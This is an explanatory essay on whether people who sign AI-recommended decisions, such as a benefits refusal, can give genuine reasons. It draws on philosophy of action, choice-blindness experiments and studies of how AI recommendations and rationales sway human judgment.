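# Whether people who act on AI advice can give genuine reasons for their decisions

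## What it means to have a reason and to give one

A duty to give reasons is a legal or professional obligation to explain a decision, usually to the person it affects. Officials must explain why they refused a benefit, and judges must explain their rulings. Doctors and company directors have narrower duties. AI systems now recommend many of the decisions these people sign. Someone who signs a recommendation and then explains it may be reporting why they made the decision, or may be justifying after the fact a conclusion that came from the AI system, and the two explanations can read exactly alike. Telling them apart is partly a matter of law and partly a matter of the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to act for a reason.

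Suppose a government office pays a disability benefit to people who cannot walk 200 metres unaided. An AI system recommends refusing a woman's claim. Three officers each receive the claim and sign the refusal.

Rosa reads the file. She finds a physiotherapist's report that the claimant walks half a kilometre to the shops, weighs it against a family doctor's letter about her pain, and agrees with the recommendation. Tom doesn't open the file. He signs because he knows that appeal tribunals have overturned very few of the system's recommendations. Simon neither reads the file nor thinks about the system's record. It is Friday afternoon and the recommendation is on his screen, so he signs. On Monday he has to write a paragraph of reasons for the refusal letter. He opens the file, finds the physiotherapist's report, and writes the same paragraph as Rosa, almost word for word.

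### Reasons that justify, reasons that move, and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three meanings of "the reason" for an action. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. A motivating reason is a consideration the person acted on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, whether or not the person had it in mind.

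The claimant's walks to the shops count in favour of refusal no matter who signs the decision, but only Rosa acted because of them. Tom acted on the basis of the system's record. Simon signed because of the hour and his habit of clicking, which he would hardly offer as reasons.

A reason can justify a decision without having moved anyone. The encyclopedia's example is a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not the reason she acts. A reason can also move someone without justifying what they do, as when Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. If the physiotherapist's report belonged to another patient with the same surname, Rosa would be in a milder version of Othello's position. Her reason would be bad but still genuine, meaning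 that it was a consideration she held when deciding and that it made a difference to the decision.

Causes are harder for the person making the decision to recognize. Rosa saw the word "refuse" before she opened the file, and it may have made her read the doctor's letter less generously. She would not mention this in her paragraph, and she might sincerely deny it.

An experiment with judges gives that worry some support. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had real judges decide an appeal, and varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent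 and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Because the experiment compared groups, it shows what influenced the judges overall, but not whether any individual judge knew about the influence and hid it or was unaware of it.

### Reasons from the case and reasons from reliability

Rosa's reason is a reason from the case, which is a fact about the matter she is deciding that counts for or against the decision. Tom's is a reason from reliability, which is the fact that an adviser, human or machine, is usually right about such matters. Tom is showing deference, which means he accepts a recommendation because of its source, without assessing the case himself.

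A puzzle that philosophers use for another purpose shows that there can be a good reason for someone to do something even though he cannot act for that reason. Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they really surprise him, and one is waiting at his house. A friend tells him that there is a very good reason to go home but can't say what it is. If Nate goes, he does what the party gives him reason to do, but he cannot go because of the party, since knowing about it would spoil the surprise. He can go only because he trusts his friend.

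Tom is in a similar position. There is a good reason to refuse the claim, and he refuses it, but he could not say what that reason is. He does have a genuine reason of his own, the record, which he held on Friday and which decided the matter for him. Whether that reason is good enough to give a claimant is a separate dispute, but the reason she is given affects how easily she can challenge the decision. She can answer the physiotherapist's report, perhaps by pointing out that she stops to rest four times on the way. To answer Tom, she would need evidence about the system's error rate on people like her, which she is unlikely to have.

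### Rationalization, pretext and confabulation

Simon's paragraph is a post hoc rationalization, a justification that was written after the decision and played no part in reaching it. He may or may not be honest in offering it, since the term describes only how the justification came about.

If he writes on Monday that he refused the claim because of the report, knowing that he had not seen the report, he is giving a pretext: a stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one. Now move to the appeal hearing eight months later. Simon has written forty such paragraphs since, and he honestly remembers reading the report before he signed. He is now confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account of why one did something, with no intent to deceive. The account is the same and just as false, and only his relation to it has changed. (A pretext need not come afterwards, either.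 The corrupt minister could have her speech about child obesity ready before she decides anything.)

The relation between having a reason and giving one depends on sincerity. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) counts a speaker as sincere if she intends to say what she says and believes it. He adds in a footnote that someone who misreports her beliefs because she is mistaken about them is not insincere. He was writing about beliefs, but the point seems to carry over to a person's account of why she made a decision.

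Simon could also be sincere and still mislead the claimant. Suppose he avoids the word "because" and writes only that she walks half a kilometre and that the benefit is for people who cannot walk 200 metres. Both statements are true, and by Monday he believes that they justify refusal, so he is sincere on Schwartzman's definition. Schwartzman therefore treats candour as a further requirement, which on one reading means giving enough information not to mislead others knowingly. He retells a story about Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. Simon's letter misleads in the same way, because the claimant will assume that somebody weighed her file before refusing her, and Simon knows that she will.

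### Four checks on a stated reason

We can't observe what Simon was thinking that Friday, so we can only test his paragraph indirectly. We can use four checks, though each misses something: whether the person held the reason at the time, whether the decision would have changed without it, whether the person can answer questions about it, and whether they would apply it to the next similar case.

Records, such as a log of when Simon opened the file, can sometimes settle whether someone held a reason at the time. But this check misses idle reasons, which a person holds but does not act on. A person can believe she has two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning, that she will have no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. Similarly, an officer could note the physiotherapist's report and then refuse the claim because the claimant was rude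 on the telephone.

Asking whether the decision would have changed without the reason catches that officer, but the test fails when a decision has more support than it needs. Schwartzman describes an appeal judge who believes that either of two legal grounds is enough for the outcome. He prefers one, but bases the opinion on the other because it is the only one his colleagues accept. If either ground were removed, he would still vote the same way, so the test would rule out both and leave him with no reason at all, which is absurd. AI advice will often create this situation. Rosa may be so used to trusting the system that she would have signed even without the report. A better question for her is what she would have done with the report but no recommendation. The test also depends on what would have happened in circumstances that never occurred. Spamann and Klöhn could vary the facts across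 a group of judges, but no one can repeat a single officer's decision with the reason removed.

Questioning people is the natural way to find out whether they are repeating someone else's explanation. If someone asks Simon on Friday evening why he preferred the physiotherapist to the family doctor, he has nothing to say. By the hearing he will have read everything and may answer better than Rosa, who has handled hundreds of claims since. Questioning favours people who have prepared, so it works best early. It also disadvantages people who judge well but explain themselves badly.

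The last check assumes that a reason applies beyond the case it was given for. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer called giving a reason "an exercise in generalization", and Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, follow him in holding that anyone who gives a reason makes a social commitment to decide similarly in similar situations. If half a kilometre was enough to refuse this claimant, it should count against the next one too. It need not settle the next claim, though, because a real reason can still be outweighed by a stronger one, so an honest officer may seem to fail the check. A dishonest officer may also pass it. Simon could adopt his Monday paragraph as a policy and follow it for years, which would make it his genuine reason for the later refusals even though it was never his reason for this one. And if a system gives similar recommendations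 for similar files, any officer who always signs will look consistent, so the check means little unless it includes cases where the system gives no recommendation or the opposite one.

Tom does well on all four, provided he states his actual reason. He had the record in mind, he would not have signed without it, he can discuss it, and he will rely on it again tomorrow. If he sends out Rosa's paragraph instead, he does no better than Simon.

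### Why institutions ask for reasons

Some people think an official explanation only has to show that a decision fits the rules, and that the official's actual thinking doesn't matter. Much law works roughly that way, and Schwartzman lists many judges and scholars who hold that courts may sometimes give reasons they do not believe, for instance to maintain public acceptance or to keep a panel of judges in agreement. How strong this view is depends on what giving reasons is for.

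Wasserman Rozen and colleagues surveyed where the law calls for reasons and found four purposes for giving them: better decisions, respect for the autonomy of the people involved, due process, and the authority of the institution.

Having to give reasons is supposed to improve people's decisions. Writing reasons out slows people down and exposes gaps, and judges sometimes find that they cannot justify in writing the conclusion they first favoured. The best evidence comes from an experimental study. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) found that judges in China who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by a biasing stimulus than judges who went straight to the decision. A forced period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the pause may matter as much as the writing. Delegating the reasons to someone else, as judges do with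 law clerks, reinforced the bias. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025) noted that there is little observational evidence on whether duties to give reasons make officials behave better in their ordinary work.

Giving a claimant reasons shows her respect because it treats her as someone who can understand and judge them, whereas a bare refusal only orders her about. People seem to want reasons even when they have to wait longer for a decision. Schwartzman cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who reported from her time on the federal appeals court in Washington that the court offered an immediate decision to any parties willing to go without a written opinion. No litigant had accepted the offer in nearly five years.

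Due process includes contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. If she is given reasons, she knows what to rebut and can judge whether an appeal is worth the money, and the reviewer has a record to work from.

Giving reasons serves an institution's own interest in authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they are given reasons, and they learn from those reasons how to act next time. In the vignette studies in *Giving Reasons as a Means to Enhance Compliance with Legal Norms* (2022), people were more inclined to comply with a legal norm when they were given good reasons for it than when they were given none, although questionable reasons might have the opposite effect.

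Wasserman Rozen and colleagues then concluded that, of these purposes, an automatically generated explanation of an algorithm's output can serve authority and very little else. The explanation doesn't improve the output, because the algorithm doesn't use it. They doubted that a machine can show anyone respect, and they thought the available tools were too approximate, and too obscure to lay people, to help much with an appeal. They were worried that explanations could still serve authority. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) cites research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no real content.

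Much of the analysis also applies to Simon, though he is a person. He wrote his paragraph too late to improve the decision, unless writing it would have led him to withdraw the refusal had the file turned out to be thin. It only appears to respect the claimant, because it invites her to argue with a consideration that nobody weighed before refusing her. A false human account is of some use for review, more than Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' verdict on machines would suggest. A tribunal can check whether she really walks half a kilometre, and if she does not, she may win. But if the system based its recommendation on a faulty data field, neither she nor the tribunal will think to look there. Only authority is served almost fully, because people accept a well-written paragraph whether or not it is true, as long as nobody finds out how it was produced.

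The duty to give reasons differs from field to field. Public agencies must set out the factual and legal basis of their decisions, and US courts are wary of reasons supplied afterwards. Judges must give reasons for both their findings of fact and their reading of the law. Doctors must explain a proposed treatment well enough for the patient to consent to it or refuse. Private companies, by contrast, have no general legal duty to explain their decisions, and their directors mostly have to account for their reasons when someone takes them to court.

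## Experiments in which people explain choices they did not make

All these duties assume that people can say why they made their decisions. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, usually by influencing someone's choice, or secretly changing it, and then asking the person to explain it.

### Stockings, and a theory of where reasons come from

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people explain an action by working out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than by looking inward and finding the cause.

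Their best-known evidence came from shoppers. Under cover of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look at the interviewer. (The researchers had been trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work.)

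People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description thought it had added to the passage's impact. Students whose copy lacked it predicted much the same effect. This supports the theory better than the stocking experiment does, because if people give the same account whether or not they had the experience, the account probably doesn't come from the experience.

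Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often everyday explanations are false. They also accepted that people's reports are correct when the real influence is easy to notice and is the kind of thing people expect to have an influence. An AI recommendation is easy to notice, but it is less clear whether an official would count it among the causes of her decision, particularly if she thinks of herself as someone who makes up her own mind.

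The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who rely on the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is all that introspection could reveal. This distinction affects what counts as a genuine reason. Suppose the last pair looked finer to a shopper because she came to it last, and she chose it because it looked finer. If she gave that as her reason, she reported it correctly, even though she was wrong about the stockings and didn't know why they looked finer to her. Rosa would be in much the same position if the word "refuse" influenced how she read the doctor's letter.

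### The wrong photograph

Like the experiment with judges, the stocking study shows what influenced the group but not what influenced any particular person. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Each person saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

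Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 percent. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces caught no more than 27 percent. The overall total rose to at most 26 percent when the researchers included everyone who claimed after the experiment to have noticed something, even those who also pointed to photographs that nobody had switched. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

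The researchers then compared these explanations with the ones the same people gave for choices they really had made. Raters who didn't know which were which found the two sets equally emotional, detailed and confident. The explanations were about the same length, and people were no more likely to have trouble finding something to say after a switch. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more after a switch, but they did so in only 5 percent of those explanations.

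Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. If the participant was sincere, these are clear cases of confabulation, because nobody can choose a face for features it lacks. Other explanations fitted only the face originally chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen it because the woman was smiling. She was giving her real reason for the original choice but applying it to the wrong photograph. Many explanations were too general to assign to either face.

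Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent believed they would have spotted such a switch.

The effect also extends to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When the researchers asked them to discuss their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just stated. *Depolarizing American voters*, an experiment that gave voters false feedback about their own survey answers, explains such results much as Nisbett and Wilson would, by proposing that people look at what they apparently answered and infer why they must have answered it. An officer who finds his signature on a refusal could infer his reasons for it in the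 same way.

### Objections to the experiments

People have little reason to remember which of two strangers' faces they liked, but the effect also appears with choices that are harder to mix up. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers taste jams and smell teas, and then switched the containers. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, shoppers detected it no more than half the time. The moral survey deals with more serious matters, but ticking a box on a survey has little consequence for the person. An official who has spent an hour on a file would presumably be harder to fool about what she decided.

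People may also notice the switch and keep quiet, out of politeness or because they assume they pressed the wrong key. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. Pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the person reported anything, and participants often failed to report switches they had detected. Grassi and colleagues concluded that people are much less blind to their own choices than earlier work suggested.

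This is a serious challenge, but it may not explain everything. Johansson and colleagues interviewed their participants with increasingly pointed questions, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned about the trick. A person's pupils could also widen in response to something they aren't aware of. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change, and called this unconscious detection.

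The Argentine study also only partly replicated earlier results. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected at most 22 percent of the changes, and the false answers shifted how some of them intended to vote. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions, so the evidence that these tricks change what people go on to do is weaker than the evidence that people will defend an answer they never gave.

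Some of Johansson's participants may have known they were holding the wrong photograph and praised it anyway. They would then have been giving a pretext instead of confabulating, but that would not help anyone who has to rely on a stated reason, because the raters found nothing in the tone or detail of the explanations to set them apart.

A different objection comes from experiments in which people explain their choices correctly. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as a home's size and nearby traffic. They then stated how much weight they had given to each. The researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. The average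 correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Beforehand, 147 decision scientists had expected a correlation of only 0.44. Other people, who saw the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly, did worse than the choosers, so the choosers probably knew something about their own thinking that an outsider could not infer.

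Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. Morris and colleagues had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, an instruction most workplaces don't give.

The two groups of results are compatible if people confabulate more when they had little basis for their choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* proposes something like this, and its full title specifies decisions "supported by weak internal variables". Someone who has compared homes on size and traffic a hundred times has reasons to report, while someone who glanced at two faces for two seconds may have none. Simon never opened the file, so he has no reasons from it to report.

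### ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma

The experiments described so far changed people's choices without their knowledge. People can see the advice an AI gives them, but they may still be mistaken about how it affected them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked whether people follow a chatbot because its arguments convince them. In May 2023 they presented 1,269 people with a classic dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger.

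Before judging whether it was right to push the stranger, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some participants saw ChatGPT's argument along with its recommendation, and others saw only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the percentage who thought pushing the stranger was right.

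| Adviser named | Argument included | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 |

The direction of the advice made a difference of between 43 and 59 percentage points. Including the argument made no statistically significant difference, whichever adviser people thought they had. (Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much each recommendation moved people from where they started.)

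Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalization, based on participants' later ratings of the advice and the adviser. People rated advice with an argument as more plausible than advice without one, but they were no more likely to follow it, so its plausibility doesn't seem to have been why they followed it. Among those who followed argued advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than people who thought it came from a moral adviser, but they rated the same words as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). The researchers suggest that people find a moral dilemma distressing, accept any way out of it, and afterwards want to justify having followed the advice. On this account, those with a moral adviser could appeal to the adviser's authority, while those with a chatbot had to tell themselves that the advice was good.

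That explanation fits the data, but others do too. Krügel and colleagues considered whether people followed ChatGPT's advice because they already found it plausible. They thought this unlikely because they had assigned people to advisers at random. But the comparison covers only people who followed the advice, and people may follow a chatbot with little authority mainly when they already find its advice convincing. Across all participants the gap was smaller, at 3.95 against 3.76. It is also unsurprising that a bare recommendation worked as well as an argued one here, since anyone can supply the argument that five lives are more than one. The experiment also measured plausibility ratings and did not require participants to give reasons for their judgment.

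A later study found that arguments do matter. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people in Russia judge eighteen trolley-type dilemmas. Some heard recordings, presented as an AI, give answers that went against the usual moral view. People mostly kept to their own opinions when the supposed AI gave only answers, but when it added a sentence or two of moral philosophy, they conformed about as much as another group did to six actors posing as fellow participants. The groups were small, and hearing a voice give one answer after another is quite unlike reading a single page of advice, so the two studies may not conflict.

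People who followed the reasoning AI also seemed to believe their answers. In the group with the reasoning AI, under 3 percent of spoken answers differed from what people put on their private forms, compared with 56 percent in the group with the actors. In an interview, one participant from the reasoning AI group acknowledged "something of a hint" from the AI but felt that "the authorship was mine". That could be true, since someone who weighs an argument and decides because of it has a genuine reason, wherever the argument came from. But someone who followed the AI first and adopted its argument afterwards might describe the experience in the same words.

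### Whether people notice what AI does to their decisions

Choice blindness also occurs when people judge AI output. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the photograph experiment with text, in what Wu describes as the first such test on people who rate chatbot answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one, as people do when AI companies collect ratings to train their models. On four of the twenty comparisons, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. One participant praised a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it stated that Lucifer is a planet.

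Clear confabulation was less common than that detection rate suggests. Only 21 percent of the justifications drew on the swapped answer, while 34.5 percent drew on the answer the person had chosen, and most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer. Wu used AI models to sort the justifications and then checked the results by hand. Nine people who never objected described the swap when Wu asked afterwards, which fits Grassi and colleagues' view that people often notice and say nothing.

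Wu's participants judged AI text rather than acting on AI advice. The evidence that people overlook the influence of AI advice is recent and mixed. Venerina and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people underestimated how much ChatGPT had swayed their moral judgments. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews tended to rank the summaries as less helpful. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them above the reviews. These people were already sceptical of AI, so a warning to be more sceptical would probably not have helped.

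In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI gave people a fixed recommendation about stocks but adapted its argument to their personal information. These people, by contrast, recognized what it was doing and reported feeling more influenced, but still shifted towards its view. Someone in that position could at least explain the decision honestly.

People can also overestimate an adviser. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or did not discuss it. Participants judged the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Large effects in imaginary trolley problems may therefore be weak evidence about decisions with money at stake. None of these experiments involved an official with a file to read and a duty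 to explain the result.

A tribunal that finds Simon sincere and articulate has learned very little about whether he held his reason when he signed. The evidence doesn't support the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reports are what need proving. False explanations can resemble true ones, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to presume that an explanation is false. Morris and colleagues' participants weighed the options themselves, paid attention while they did it, and mostly described their own priorities well. Rosa is in a similar position, except that she saw a recommendation first. Simon is more like a participant who was handed the wrong photograph and had to explain why he chose it.

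## What happens when the AI supplies the explanation as well

Simon had to write his own paragraph because the system had given him only a recommendation. Current systems write the paragraph too. Suppose that on Friday the word "refuse" appears above four sentences about the physiotherapist's report, the walk to the shops and the 200-metre rule. Simon reads them and signs, and on Monday he pastes them into the letter. The paragraph is no longer a post hoc rationalization, because he read it before he decided. But he still hasn't opened the file, and he may have signed because of the word "refuse" alone. The four sentences also may not describe what led the system to recommend refusal.

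### Screening proposals at MIT

The experiment closest to Simon's situation took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures tackling social problems. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 proposals drawn at random from 531 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Screeners decide only whether a proposal should go forward to outside reviewers. Of the 228, 72 were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates and 156 were students, though press reports describe them all as experienced evaluators.

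Each person screened proposals under two of three conditions: with no AI, with a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendation plus a written rationale. They always had the full proposal, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. Some criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed and whether the proposal addressed the challenge. Others called for judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

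GPT-4 was stricter than the screeners. It recommended passing 42 percent of the proposals, while people working without it passed 68 percent. The table shows how often people's decisions matched the AI's recommendation, as a percentage. (People in the "No AI" column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often the two would have agreed anyway.)

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
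|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Fail on a judgment criterion | 24 | 44 | 56 |

Most of the change came from the recommendation alone. The rationale made no detectable difference when the AI recommended a pass or a failure on factual grounds. So a screener who repeats the AI's rationale when she rejects a proposal for lacking a prototype would probably have rejected it without that rationale. Her repeating it is weak evidence that it influenced her decision, though she may still have checked for the prototype herself.

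The rationale did shift people's decisions on judgment criteria, by a further 12 percentage points, and it influenced experts about as much as students. Screeners also had the least to check the rationale against in these decisions.

Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks for most participants. When the AI gave a rationale for failing a proposal on factual grounds, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. When it recommended failure on a judgment criterion without a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to reject the proposal. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who see only a "fail" search the proposal to find out what is wrong, and that people given a rationale don't feel they have to. This explanation is tentative, since the researchers didn't control how much anyone clicked and people took about as long under all three conditions. Someone who searches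 a proposal for faults because an AI recommended failing it is also likely to find some.

The researchers also assessed the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the verdict of four human experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026). The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that both groups with AI did better than people without it. A newer version of the research, quoted by Wright in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. Both versions found that adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions.

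The newer version also reports that the rationales did harm by leading people to follow the AI's mistaken rejections more often, and so to turn away more proposals that the experts wanted to advance. This is partly due to how the researchers set up the AI. They required 75 percent confidence for a pass because Solve wanted to screen out more than half the entries, and they called that threshold somewhat arbitrary. A lenient AI with equally fluent rationales might have led people to pass too many weak proposals instead.

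### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A human decision-maker is most useful when she has information that the system lacks. Rosa, for example, may know from a phone call that the claimant stops four times on the way to the shops. Chen, Gao and Liang tested how people use such knowledge when they can read an AI's reasoning, in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025).

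The researchers had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a hidden formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should be hired. Participants worked out the pattern from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI saw the personality score. For the next 20, participants saw it and were told that the AI did not. For each candidate, they made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a brief or long version of the AI's reasoning.

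Once people had the extra score, they agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent if they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7 percent if they saw long reasoning. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning.

The loss is small, and all three groups made better decisions when they knew more. Part of the loss may also come from the starting point, because reading the reasoning had helped people a little in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge. Still, these participants had already committed to an answer and knew exactly what the AI was missing, which should have made them hard to sway. If an explanation leads Rosa to give less weight to the telephone call, her reasons are less her own, even if every sentence in the explanation is true.

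*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that the tone of an AI's explanation made little difference. The researchers asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. The AI's prediction came alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations detectably changed participants' accuracy, but people relied more on the AI when it gave one, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell good predictions from bad ones.

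For *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. On those figures, explanations improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 52 percent of the time. A hospital might reasonably be content with that, but the improvement comes from students deferring to the AI more, not from judging its advice better.

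### Explanations that people can check

In some experiments, explanations improved people's answers. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus in which 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60 percent of the time. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5 percent, while those who also read an explanation from a language model scored 72.5 percent. The second group outscored the AI, so they cannot have followed it every time, and they were right on 47.5 percent of the questions it got wrong. People who read explanations written by human experts scored 55.5 percent.

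The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, where people choose the shape that completes a pattern. In one study, 27 people scored 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent once they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. In a larger study, people who read an explanation recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw the AI's estimate of its own accuracy, but the differences in recovery between the groups were not statistically significant. The researchers later dropped the phrase "persuasion paradox" from their paper's title.

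The contrast probably arises because a reader can check an explanation of a written argument by rereading the argument, but has to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes, which may take as long as solving the puzzle. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people consider how much effort checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* recounts an earlier reading experiment in which checking the AI's explanation took as much work as doing the task, and people accepted the AI's answer.

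The effort of checking would also explain the results at MIT Solve. A screener can look for a prototype in the proposal but can't look up whether the proposal is "good enough", and it was on the second kind of question that rationales persuaded screeners to follow the AI.

Changing the layout of an explanation can make it easier to check. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared written AI rationales with diagrams of the same content, which used boxes for premises and conclusions and lines to show which statements supported or opposed which. The 204 participants answered 15 questions, first alone and then again after seeing a rationale. For five of the questions, the rationale argued for a wrong answer.

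On verbal logic problems, people who saw diagrams were 14 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong rationale and 13 points more likely to correct the error. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the gap in corrections was 18 points. On visual puzzles the diagrams did harm, and people corrected 23 points fewer errors than with text. Preferences ran the other way in both cases. People were less satisfied with the diagrams on verbal problems, where the diagrams helped, and more satisfied with them on visual ones. An office that picked its explanation format by asking staff which they liked would, on this evidence, pick the wrong one. (Everyone in the study saw a rationale of some kind, so it can't show whether either format is better than none.)

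Expertise may help too, though the evidence is thinner. DHInsights, a digital health outlet, reports on a study in which AI explanations brought physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy, but did not significantly improve that accuracy.

Whether a benefits officer can check the paragraph depends largely on how specific it is. If it cites the physiotherapist's finding of half a kilometre, she can look it up in the report. If it concludes that "the evidence as a whole indicates adequate mobility", she would have to redo the assessment to check, which she probably won't do at the end of the week.

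### Whether the explanation is the system's own reason

An explanation can fail before anyone reads it if it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually produced the AI's output. Even a fluent, relevant and true explanation can be unfaithful. In Communications of the ACM, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compared image-recognition systems to people. People who recognize a cat can mention its pointy ears and tail afterwards, but in his view that doesn't explain how they recognized it, and "generating that kind of account is a different task."

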